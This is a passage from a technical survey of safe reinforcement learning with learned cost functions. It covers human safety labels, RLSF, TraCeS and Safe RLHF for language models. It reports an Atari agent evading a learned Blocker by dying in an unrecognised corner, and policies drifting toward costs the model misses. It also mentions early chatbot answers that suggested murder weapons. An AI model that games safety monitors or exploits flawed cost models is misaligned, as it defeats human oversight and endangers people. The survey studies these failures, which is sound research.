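Over an endless run with γ below 1, the weights γ^t sum to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying each weight by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1, so they form an average over the states and actions the policy visits, with earlier visits counting for more. Writing E_π for that average gives

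J_ĉ(π) − J_c(π) = E_π[ĉ(s, a) − c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

For an undiscounted episode of T steps, T replaces 1/(1 − γ), so small errors add up. If a cost function is too low by an average of 0.01 per step, it underestimates the total cost of a 1,000-step episode by 10, which is 40% of a budget of 25.

The average also depends on the policy. Suppose ĉ misses a cost of 1 for each step spent cutting in close ahead of a lorry. An untrained policy might do this in 0.1% of its steps, so ĉ misses 1 unit of cost per 1,000 steps. But the manoeuvre saves time and ĉ assigns it no cost, so training makes it more common. If it reaches 4% of steps, ĉ misses 40 units per 1,000. Where ĉ is too high, the policy learns to avoid those situations, so they count for less in the average. Training thus tends to move the policy towards missed costs, and a cost function that was accurate on an earlier policy's data may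 be badly wrong for the final one.

The multiplier does not correct this, because the same wrong function supplies the costs it responds to.

The example of the robot with two routes shows both kinds of error. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, the slow route earns 6 at a cost of 10, and the robot's cost budget is 25. Suppose one cost model counts only 20 of the fast route's 40 units of cost but is correct for the slow route, while another doubles every cost.

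| Cost model | Share of fast route | Reward | Cost according to the model | True cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1/2 | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Misses half the fast route's cost | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Doubles all costs | 1/12 | 6.33 | 25 | 12.5 |

With the missed cost, the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the budget by 15. With doubled costs, the routes appear to cost 80 and 20, so the robot can take the fast route only one time in twelve. It stays safe but gives up 1.67 units of reward and leaves half its budget unused.

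For the correct half-and-half policy, the first model underestimates the cost by 10 and the second overestimates it by 25. Optimisation increases the first error to 20 and reduces the second to 12.5. Anyone who knew about the errors could compensate by changing the budget to 15 in the first case and 50 in the second.

### Where a written cost is better

Many constraints are easy to write. Checking a speed limit takes one comparison with a speed that the vehicle already measures. Checking a joint limit means comparing a robot arm's angles with the range its manufacturer allows, and checking an energy budget means adding up power over time. In these cases a known number defines the constraint, so learning the cost from examples means estimating a boundary the programmer already knows, and the estimate will usually be slightly wrong.

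Chirra and colleagues compared a written cost with a learned one on three simulated robots that had to run below a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian earned rewards of 2,787, 1,705 and 2,947 with the written cost, while their method earned 2,113, 1,409 and 2,783 with the learned cost. Violation rates were below 1% in every case. The comparison exaggerates how much reward was lost by learning the cost, because the written-cost figures come from the best run and the learned-cost figures are averages over six runs.

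The driving experiments also relied on a written cost. A script labelled safety in three highway situations, using a function of speed, position and distance to other vehicles. Writing a driving cost is evidently feasible for a few fixed situations, though the argument against writing one is stronger for open traffic.

Learning a cost function does not remove the problem of validation either. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and they consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly for driving. A sensible compromise would be to write the costs that have a clear formula and learn only the rest, since a CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget.

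### Yes-or-no costs with a permitted frequency

Roy and colleagues make written costs easier to combine by allowing only indicators, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Dividing the expected total by the sum of the discount weights gives the frequency of the behaviour, so the designer can state every budget as a percentage of steps. For example, a motorway rule could allow a gap of under two seconds in at most 1% of steps. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer swaps the 0 and the 1.

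This removes the search for weights and a preliminary experiment that other cost functions may need. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work whose researchers had to train an unconstrained agent to see what range of costs to expect before choosing a budget.

Roy and colleagues tested the idea on video-game characters with up to five rules, such as staying out of lava and looking at a marker 90% of the time. The Lagrangian method worked when each rule was applied alone. With all five at once, the agent obeyed the rules but failed to learn the main task. They then added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and used its multiplier to strengthen the main reward as well. With this change, the agent learned to reach the goal and obey all five rules. The method also worked with four rules in a much larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps.

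The driving model that Girgis and colleagues trained scored 0.651 on real scenes before reinforcement learning and 0.774 after training with costs of this kind. Training instead with fixed weights, which they had chosen by hand after studying the model's behaviour, lowered the score from 0.651 to 0.623 in the better of two versions. Training with a reward that fell to zero after any serious violation lowered it to 0.612.

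Frequencies determine how much each rule counts, but someone must still define an aggressive lane change. The two-value cost also does not reflect severity, so a gap of 1.9 seconds counts the same as one of 0.2 seconds. A limit of 1% allows 36 seconds of close following in an hour, which could all come in one stretch.

### Successor representations for a new cost

The expense of rewriting includes retraining the agent. The method of Girstl and colleagues, which separates where the agent will go from what it costs to be there, reduces this expense by using a successor representation. In its simplest form, M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. If the cost depends only on the state, the expected future cost is

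K(s, a) = Σ_s′ M(s, a, s′) c(s′)

Suppose overtaking from a certain position leads to an expected four steps in the outer lane, two of them with a short gap. If each step with a short gap costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, overtaking has an expected cost of 2. If a new rule adds a cost of 0.5 for each step in the outer lane, the expected cost rises to 4. The agent can calculate the new cost without driving again.

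Large problems have too many states for such a table, so Girstl and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of learned features φ(s,a) and approximate the cost as a weighted sum, w·φ(s,a). A neural network predicts the discounted total of each feature, and multiplying these totals by w gives the expected future cost.

Refitting w alone gives only an approximation once behaviour changes, because M describes the future under a particular policy. A new cost may also lead the agent into places it used to avoid, for which it has no good features. Girstl and colleagues addressed this by pretraining the features on random observations from the whole environment.

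They trained an agent to walk around a diamond-shaped pattern of costly cells, then replaced the pattern with a large square or with its own inverse, which made the previously safe cells costly. With the square, refitting only the reward and cost weights changed the agent's path. The agent also found a way through the inverted pattern. Retraining the whole network for another 100,000 updates generally helped the pretrained agents but sometimes made the others worse.

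The environment was simple, with a two-dimensional position as the state and four possible moves. Before any change of cost, the method reached the goal safely in over 60% of attempts with two rooms and over 30% with three, and Girstl and colleagues report that no competing method did so consistently. However, they tuned their own method and left most competitors on default settings. Driving would be much harder because its costs may not fit a weighted sum of features, and steering requires continuous actions, which their method does not yet support. A new traffic rule would still require someone to write a function or label some driving.

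## Costs learned from safe and unsafe labels

A person may recognise a risky overtake on video even if they cannot write a formula for it. Safety labels rely on this ability. The smallest unit of behaviour a label can cover is a single action in a single state.

### Blocking actions in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games. Whenever the agent proposed an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The program stored every state and action, and whether the person had blocked the action. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these records, called the Blocker, took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers first set the Blocker's threshold so low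 that it blocked many harmless actions, then raised the threshold until the agent could learn the game.

The experiments used catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. With oversight, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still one death in every 10,000 frames.

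An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying at that moment, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait for the Coyote there, a position that looked different from the rest of the game. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. Training had moved the policy towards a cost that the classifier missed. Saunders and colleagues went through the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

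They also tried replacing the blocks with a large penalty for each catastrophe. The penalised agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once an agent avoids a bad action, it stops receiving examples of the penalty, and later updates can make the action more likely again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

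The labour needed depends mostly on how rare catastrophes are. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

An agent that already plays carefully attempts a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples of these attempts would take 110 days of watching, even for a rule as simple as staying away from the bottom of the screen.

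Recent work on robots automates more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns during training when to step in, which action to substitute and when to return control, with a person as backup.

### Asking between episodes

An overseer who has to block actions must watch all the time. SABRE, an algorithm from *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), instead queries an evaluator between episodes. The evaluator receives a state the agent has already seen and an action, which the agent need not have tried, and answers whether the action would be safe in that state.

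SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards those that contradict the evaluator's answers. Suppose every candidate has the form "accelerating is safe if the gap ahead exceeds some distance", and the evaluator has labelled accelerating safe at 60 metres and unsafe at 10. Rules with cut-offs between 10 and 60 metres are still possible, and only some of them permit accelerating at 30. If the car is 30 metres behind a lorry, it takes an action that every remaining rule permits, and SABRE later queries the evaluator about whether accelerating would have been safe. If the answer is yes, the cut-off must lie between 10 and 30 metres.

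During this phase, the agent is rewarded for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree, because labels for those states are the most useful. It uses only policies that are safe under every remaining rule. Once the rules rarely disagree, it trains on the real task under the same restriction.

The agent never takes an unsafe action during or after training, and with high probability its final policy is within ε of the best safe one. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies 1/ε by 100 and its logarithm by 3.

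This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true rule must be among the candidates, the answers must be correct, and the agent must know one policy that is always safe, such as standing still. The proof of near-optimality also requires a learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and limits on the complexity of both the environment and the set of rules. Bennett and colleagues call the assumption about the candidate rules a major limitation. If the true rule is missing, the agent can take unsafe actions that every remaining candidate permits.

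The experiment used a small artificial problem with four actions and five-step episodes. Across 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and reached nearly the best possible return, using labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The candidate rules were linear, so a standard optimisation routine could check whether any two of them disagreed, but there is no equally simple check for neural networks.

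*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning a robot's safety constraint from a user's corrections. The robot plans ahead with a known model of its own motion and a constraint built from a weighted sum of features. When the user corrects it, for example with "left", the method uses only the direction of the correction to rule out some of the possible weights. If suitable weights exist, the number of corrections has an upper bound. Otherwise, the method can report that no constraint of the chosen form fits. In tests with real users in two simulation games and on a robot arm that poured water, tens of corrections were enough. However, the method needs a model of the robot's motion and suitable features, which many reinforcement learning problems lack.

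### One label for a whole segment

Chirra and colleagues wanted to avoid both restrictive assumptions about the cost function and the effort of labelling single steps. Their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), alternates between collecting labels and training. The current policy runs for several episodes, and the evaluator watches some of them, then labels each k-step segment as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. A cost model learns from these labels, and PPO-Lagrangian then improves the policy using the model's costs.

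Let p(s,a) be the model's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the model multiplies their probabilities:

P(segment safe) = Π_t p(s_t, a_t)

The natural way to train the model is to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Let y be 1 for a segment labelled safe and 0 for one labelled unsafe. The loss for one segment is then

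−[ y Σ_t log p(s_t, a_t) + (1 − y) log(1 − Π_t p(s_t, a_t)) ]

The product makes long segments hard to learn from. If the model gives each of 100 steps a 0.95 probability of being safe, the probability for the whole segment is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.006. The model already predicts "unsafe" with 99.4% confidence, and an unsafe label hardly changes it because the slope of the loss with respect to any one step's probability is only about 0.006. If the product is instead 0.999 and the label is "unsafe", the slope is about 1,000, which can ruin the model in one update. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss on whole trajectories, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

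They replaced 1 − Π p with Π (1 − p), which turns the loss for one segment into a sum over its steps:

−[ y Σ_t log p(s_t, a_t) + (1 − y) Σ_t log(1 − p(s_t, a_t)) ]

In effect, this surrogate loss copies the segment's label onto every step and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. For a step in an unsafe segment with a predicted probability of 0.95 of being safe, the slope of the loss is now 20, regardless of the segment's length.

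The surrogate is never smaller than the original loss, so making it small makes the original small too, but the two can have very different minima. Suppose a 100-step segment has one unsafe step. A model that correctly gives this step probability 0 of being safe and the other 99 steps probability 1 has an original loss of zero, but its surrogate loss is infinite because log(1 − p) is minus infinity for each safe step. Since the surrogate penalises the correct answer, the method has to rely on the same safe steps also appearing in safe segments.

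### A safe state beside a hazard

The best solution under the surrogate loss follows from counting. Let d_g(s,a) be how often a state-action pair occurs in segments labelled safe, and d_b(s,a) how often it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. The pair contributes −d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p) to the loss, which is lowest at

p(s,a) = d_g(s,a) / (d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a))

The cost model ĉ is 1 if this is below one half and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore counts as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

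Suppose the delivery robot often crosses a safe lobby before entering the corridor where people walk. One position in the lobby appears in 100 labelled segments. In 70 of them the robot goes on into the corridor, so the evaluator correctly labels those segments unsafe. The estimate for the lobby is 30/100, which is below one half, so ĉ assigns a cost of 1 to each step there. If the slow route spends 12 steps in the lobby and the fast route avoids it, the slow route's estimated cost is 22 instead of 10. The robot can then take the fast route only one time in six without exceeding its budget of 25. It earns 6.67 instead of 8, at a true cost of only 15.

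Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments help because fewer of them would contain both the lobby and the corridor. If the evaluator labels single steps, the error disappears. More data helps only if the robot's behaviour varies, so that it crosses the lobby more often without entering the corridor. Ten times as many segments from the same policy would give 300 safe and 700 unsafe segments, and lead to the same error.

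A policy that avoids the lobby will not collect those segments. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop is one reason policies became too cautious when the program kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback. If the cost model instead misses a danger, the policy goes there, and the evaluator can receive the new trajectories. Continued labelling can therefore correct the drift towards missed costs, provided the evaluator recognises the danger.

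Raising the budget can offset the overestimate. In a task where a car circles inside a boundary, adding a constant to the budget improved performance, and larger constants helped more. But nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance, and a constant larger than the overestimate can allow unsafe policies.

### Does safe under the learned cost mean safe?

All the errors in the lobby example make the robot more cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that this holds generally, and conclude that any policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. By definition, an unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its d_g is zero. Its estimated probability of being safe is therefore also zero, and ĉ assigns it a cost. This means the learned cost is never below the true cost.

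The proof requires every unsafe segment to be labelled correctly. Occasional random mistakes do little harm, because of the cut-off at one half. If the evaluator randomly overlooks one violation in five, about four-fifths of the segments containing an unsafe step are still labelled unsafe, given enough segments. But if a parked van regularly hides a pedestrian crossing from the evaluator, the evaluator may label most segments with a violation there as safe, which would make ĉ 0 at the crossing. Collecting more labels from the same viewpoint would not correct this error.

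It also requires every state-action pair to appear in the labelled data, because the formula gives 0/0 for any pair that doesn't. Chirra and colleagues state this assumption, but it can never hold for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. A neural network then has to estimate the cost of unlabelled states from similar labelled ones. It may classify a narrow hazard as safe because the labelled states around it are safe, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The network may also fail to learn the exact ratio for labelled states.

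The guarantee thus applies to an ideal case in which a reliable evaluator has filled in the whole table of costs. It also assumes that the policy meets the budget under ĉ, which PPO-Lagrangian does not ensure.

### Choosing what to label

An evaluator cannot watch every trajectory, so RLSF shows only those with at least e new states. To decide whether a state is new, it multiplies the state vector by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a short binary code. Vectors that point in similar directions tend to share a code. RLSF counts how often each code has occurred in the labelled data and treats a state as new if its code has a count of zero.

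As the policy stabilizes, it reaches fewer new states, so queries become less frequent without a preset schedule. In one comparison by Chirra and colleagues, this novelty-based querying used about 1,950 queries and performed better than alternatives with a budget of 2,000. The alternatives selected trajectories either at random or by the model's uncertainty, at a constant or decreasing rate. Among them, uncertainty worked better than random selection, and a decreasing rate worked better than a constant one. The results are averages of only three runs.

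Using novelty as a proxy for uncertainty saves compute, but it can fail when the model's predictions are uncertain for familiar states. The lobby position, for example, is familiar after 100 segments, but its label is wrong. The program also treats two states with the same code as known after encountering one of them, even though one may be safe and the other unsafe.

### The original results

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks. All the labels came from a script that read the simulator's true cost, so they contained no mistakes or inconsistencies. The table shows seven of the tasks. The RLSF rewards are again averages, and the PPO-Lagrangian rewards come from the best run with the true cost. The number of labels is calculated from the number of trajectories shown to the script and the segment length.

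| Task | One label covers | Labels | RLSF reward | PPO-Lagrangian reward | RLSF safety result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Circle | 500 steps | 890 | 36.42 | 45.26 | 1.9% of steps unsafe |
| Car Circle | 500 steps | 1,063 | 9.37 | 14.34 | 0.54% of steps unsafe |
| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 steps | 647 | 16.09 | 22.62 | 0.01% of steps unsafe |
| Point Goal | 1 step | 7.9 million | 24.65 | 26.16 | cost 35.08, budget 40 |
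| Car Goal | 1 step | 3.9 million | 24.28 | 27.37 | cost 41.25, budget 40 |
| Point Push | 1 step | 6.4 million | 2.68 | 6.00 | cost 30.51, budget 35 |
| Car Push | 1 step | 3.4 million | 1.54 | 3.07 | cost 27.69, budget 35 |

In seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best PPO-Lagrangian run. It did better overall than two methods that imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones, even though they received feedback on every trajectory. PPO-Lagrangian itself had a cost of 41.67 on Car Goal, so RLSF's slight excess there may not come from the learned cost.

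The number of labels seems to be the most important column. With one label per episode, RLSF learned a usable cost from several hundred to about 4,000 labels, which a patient person could supply. But on the Goal and Push tasks, it used labels for every step. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured, labelling Point Goal would take 73 days nonstop. Chirra and colleagues explain that the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so a label for a long segment gives little information about which step was unsafe. When they tried longer segments on Point Goal, the model overestimated costs much more and performance dropped significantly.

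The driving tests also used labels for every step, because an untrained driver was unsafe so often that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. The tests covered a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic. RLSF had about as few violations as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and far fewer than PPO without constraints. But the script's cost depended only on positions and speeds, so the tests did not include the judgements about aggressive or risky driving that motivate learning a cost.

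Chirra and colleagues also trained the four-legged Doggo robot using cost models learned with the simple Point robot, without new labels. To allow this, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the model's input. On the Circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with the transferred cost and 2.69 with the true one, and violations were below 1% in both cases. On the Goal task, it earned 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one, at costs of 37.31 and 40.86 against a budget of 40. These results only weakly support the idea that cost functions are reusable, because Doggo made little progress on the Goal task with either cost, while Point earned about 25.

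### A tolerance instead of a single unsafe step

RLSF's labelling rule treats one unsafe step in a segment the same as 50, but people may judge by degree. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), which studies rewards, models the probability of a thumbs-up as rising smoothly with the segment's total reward. Applied to safety, the same model would make an unsafe label more likely as small violations accumulate.

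Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, assumed that the evaluator rejects a run once its unsafe behaviour exceeds some tolerance. The learner is given neither the cost nor the tolerance. At each step of the run, a network with memory outputs a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the probability that the run is still acceptable. The product of these factors is the probability for the whole run, and training fits it directly to the labels. Low and colleagues kept the kind of product that RLSF had abandoned, but limited how small each factor could be to keep it stable. On most tasks, they also provided a label for the run so far every 20 steps.

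The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. If a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, its factor is 1/3 and its cost is 1.10. Requiring at least 90% of runs to be acceptable gives a budget of −log 0.9, or 0.105, so a policy could take such a step in about one run in ten. PPO-Lagrangian can use these costs like any others.

In a comparison on eight tasks with a true budget of 25, TraCeS kept its average cost within the budget on all eight and RLSF on seven. TraCeS earned more reward on six. RLSF's cost was below 6 on five tasks, which fits its tendency to overestimate cost. Each method had a disadvantage in the comparison. RLSF was given the budget and TraCeS was not. Both received the same labels, but these marked a run as safe even if it had a few unsafe steps, which violated the assumption behind RLSF's derivation.

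### Labels from people

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that their method needs tests with human evaluators. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost from comparisons and also assumes noise-free feedback.

In a small test by Low and colleagues, a human annotator watched a simulated running robot and labelled whether it fell within 150 steps. The policy received no task reward, so it learned only from these labels. With 100 labelled trajectories in each of three runs, TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF. This is evidence that TraCeS works with few human labels, but a fall is easy to see, so annotators would have little to disagree about.

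Labels are more likely to be wrong near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where states are harder to judge. *COLLIE* (2026), a method for discovering robot skills, simulates this by assigning random labels to states in a band around the boundary, and it still performed well. The number of labels mattered more. On one task, cutting the number of labels from 40 to 20 reduced the number of safe states the robot covered from 1,333 to 1,036 and raised the standard deviation from 129 to 592.

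When there are few labels, much depends on which trajectories are labelled. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) includes an experiment on 15 tasks in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded behaviour. A classifier trained on 50, 100, 200 or 400 labelled trajectories selected the safe recordings, and the policy imitated those. The policy was safe on 11, 12, 11 and 13 tasks respectively, so eight times as many labels made only a small difference. But the tasks on which it was safe varied with the sample of labelled trajectories, so a developer with a single sample could not tell from these averages whether the policy was safe on a particular task.

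An evaluator may also be unable to judge a segment. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a real user labelled 50-step segments of driving produced by a learned model of the environment. The model sometimes generated visual artefacts, so the user could skip unclear segments. Skipping avoids forced guesses, but it leaves gaps in the labels where the model is least reliable.

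People also use the same rating scale differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated segments of robot behaviour, and some put only a single trajectory into certain rating classes. The paper warns against relying on simulated feedback, and although its participants rated performance, the warning applies equally to a scripted safety evaluator.

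Finally, it may matter whether feedback is requested or volunteered. RLSF selects what to show and requests feedback on it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such queries with feedback that people working beside a robot gave whenever they chose. There was less volunteered feedback, but it was more sensitive to safety violations and captured more about how safe people felt. If a familiar movement makes a co-worker uneasy, they could report it as it happens, but a query based on novelty would miss it.

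## Costs learned from comparisons: Safe RLHF for language models

A yes-or-no safety label puts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas in the same class. If evaluators also compare unsafe answers with each other, a cost model can learn which is worse. This approach suits language models because nobody has a formula for how harmful a text is.

### Harm without a formula

Text has no quantity like distance or speed that could be measured as a cost. A search for dangerous words would flag the harmless question "How do I kill a frozen program?" and could miss friendly advice to stop taking insulin. Searching for refusals also fails, because a response can include both a refusal and harmful advice. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked one of their early models for the ideal murder weapon. It declined to answer, suggested a small concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun, and then declined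 again.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a budget. In CMDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Harm often depends on the whole answer, so Dai and colleagues assign the entire cost to the last token. The expected total cost is then the average cost of an answer.

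### Scores from comparisons

It is hard to say how harmful a text is on a numerical scale, but often easier to say which of two texts is worse. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. For two answers y_1 and y_2 to the same prompt x, it assumes

P(y_1 judged more harmful than y_2) = σ(ĉ(x, y_1) − ĉ(x, y_2))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Suppose 100 people compare detailed instructions for picking a neighbour's lock with a vague outline, and 88 call the instructions more harmful. The difference that fits best is ln(88/12), or about 2, so the scores could be 3 and 1. If only 73 people had chosen the instructions, the difference would be about 1. The scale therefore reflects how consistently people agree, which is not the same as how much damage an answer would do.

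### The missing zero point

The scores 103 and 101 fit the 100 choices as well as 3 and 1, because only the difference enters the formula. People compare only answers to the same prompt, so a model could add 5 to the score of every answer about locks and subtract 5 from the score of every answer about drugs and still fit the data equally well.

This makes a budget meaningless. The delivery robot's two routes have costs of 40 and 10. Even if we could learn from comparisons that the costs differ by exactly 30, we could not tell whether they were 40 and 10, 20 and −10, or 60 and 30. With the budget of 25, costs of 20 and −10 would allow the fast route every time, while costs of 60 and 30 would rule out both routes.

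This problem does not arise with a fixed penalty weight w, where w·c is subtracted from the reward. Raising every cost by 20 lowers both routes' scores by 20w, so the better route stays the same. Reward models can therefore learn from comparisons alone, but a budget also requires information about where acceptable behaviour ends.

### Two judgements on each answer

Dai and colleagues' annotators first check each answer, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, self-harm and financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, when a prompt asked how to become a serial killer, one answer was a well-organised reply, and another refused and explained the legal risks. The first ranks higher for helpfulness and the second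 for harmlessness. With only one ranking, annotators would have to decide how much each quality counts.

This scheme came from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset whose experiments had already combined PPO-Lagrangian with a learned cost model.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. If y_1 is the more helpful answer in a pair, its loss is

−log σ(r̂(x, y_1) − r̂(x, y_2))

which is small when r̂ gives y_1 a much higher score. For the cost model, y_1 is the more harmful answer, and each answer also has a sign s, which is +1 if the annotators labelled it unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The loss is

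−log σ(ĉ(x, y_1) − ĉ(x, y_2)) − log σ(s_1 ĉ(x, y_1)) − log σ(s_2 ĉ(x, y_2))

The first term fits the comparison. The other two are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. If y_1 is unsafe and y_2 is safe, costs of 1 and −1 give a loss of 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.75. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.13, but the safe answer now has a cost of 2, which raises the total to 2.27. The safety labels therefore set the zero point of the cost scale, which the comparisons alone do not determine.

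Dai and colleagues show that the added terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. They imagine an answer with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Labelling an answer unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than this imaginary one.

Training the cost model on comparisons as well as safety labels still helps. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

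### Fine-tuning against the budget

Ideally, every possible answer to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their budget d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. A negative budget leaves a margin by requiring the average cost to be well below zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

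The language model writes two answers to each prompt, the two learned models score them, and PPO adjusts the language model using the reward and the cost weighted by λ. A penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limits how much its answers change. The multiplier follows a running average of the cost:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (J_ĉ(π) − d)

If λ is 1, α is 0.01 and the average cost is 2 above the budget, one update raises λ to about 1.02. This is PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier update applied to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero. The program also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause huge updates.

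### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They ran the whole procedure three times to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model and trained new reward and cost models on them. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that had produced harmful answers to the prompt set. In one case, Beaver-v1 complied with a request for a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official.

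A local company supplied the annotators. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the judgements they checked. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements. When annotators instead gave a single overall preference, they agreed on 61.65% of judgements, and the researchers' approval rate fell below 80%.

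The learned models' accuracy on test data was as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model identifies the more helpful answer | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model identifies the more harmful answer | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model separates safe from unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The values in the last row drop after the first round. From then on, the answers came from a model trained to look safe, and some of the prompts came from deliberate attacks. Dai and colleagues do not analyse the cause of the drop, but both changes would make classification harder.

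On the evaluation prompts, annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the two models' answers, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. The annotators who flagged harmful answers came from the same trained workforce that labelled the training data, so the 2.45% reflects that workforce's standard of harm.

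*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, supports using two rankings. Models trained with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better on both than models trained with a single preference.

These results are outdated as measures of model quality. Alpaca-7B was built on the first LLaMA model, and Dai and colleagues already expected better performance from its successor. Much more capable models have since replaced both. The experiment is still useful for comparing training methods that start from the same model, and later papers use the Beaver models as baselines.

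### Fixed weights on reward and cost

Dai and colleagues also trained on r̂ − w·ĉ with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4.

This does not prove that a changing weight is necessary. The penalty for moving away from the starting model removes ties like the one between the delivery robot's routes, so in theory each fixed weight has a single best policy. If the rest of the training is the same, one of those weights should give the same policy as the budget. A finer search, perhaps between 1 and 2, might have come closer. Safe RLHF's practical advantage is finding a workable weight in one run instead of seven.

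### Whose judgement counts as harm

The cost model learns what annotators would call harmful, which may differ from the harm an answer causes. Researchers chose the 14 harm categories, one of which is controversial topics and politics. A balanced explanation of an abortion law could count as a risk in this category. The annotators' entry test selected people who agreed with the researchers. Even so, about a third of safety judgements conflicted, compared with about half if annotators had chosen randomly between two answers.

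Dai and colleagues reply that complete agreement is neither realistic nor affordable, and that insisting on it could introduce more of the researchers' own biases. Selecting for agreement also makes the labeling standard more stable, but that standard can still be narrow. Another company's annotators, or the people affected by the answers, might draw the boundary elsewhere.

### Severe answers within a safe average

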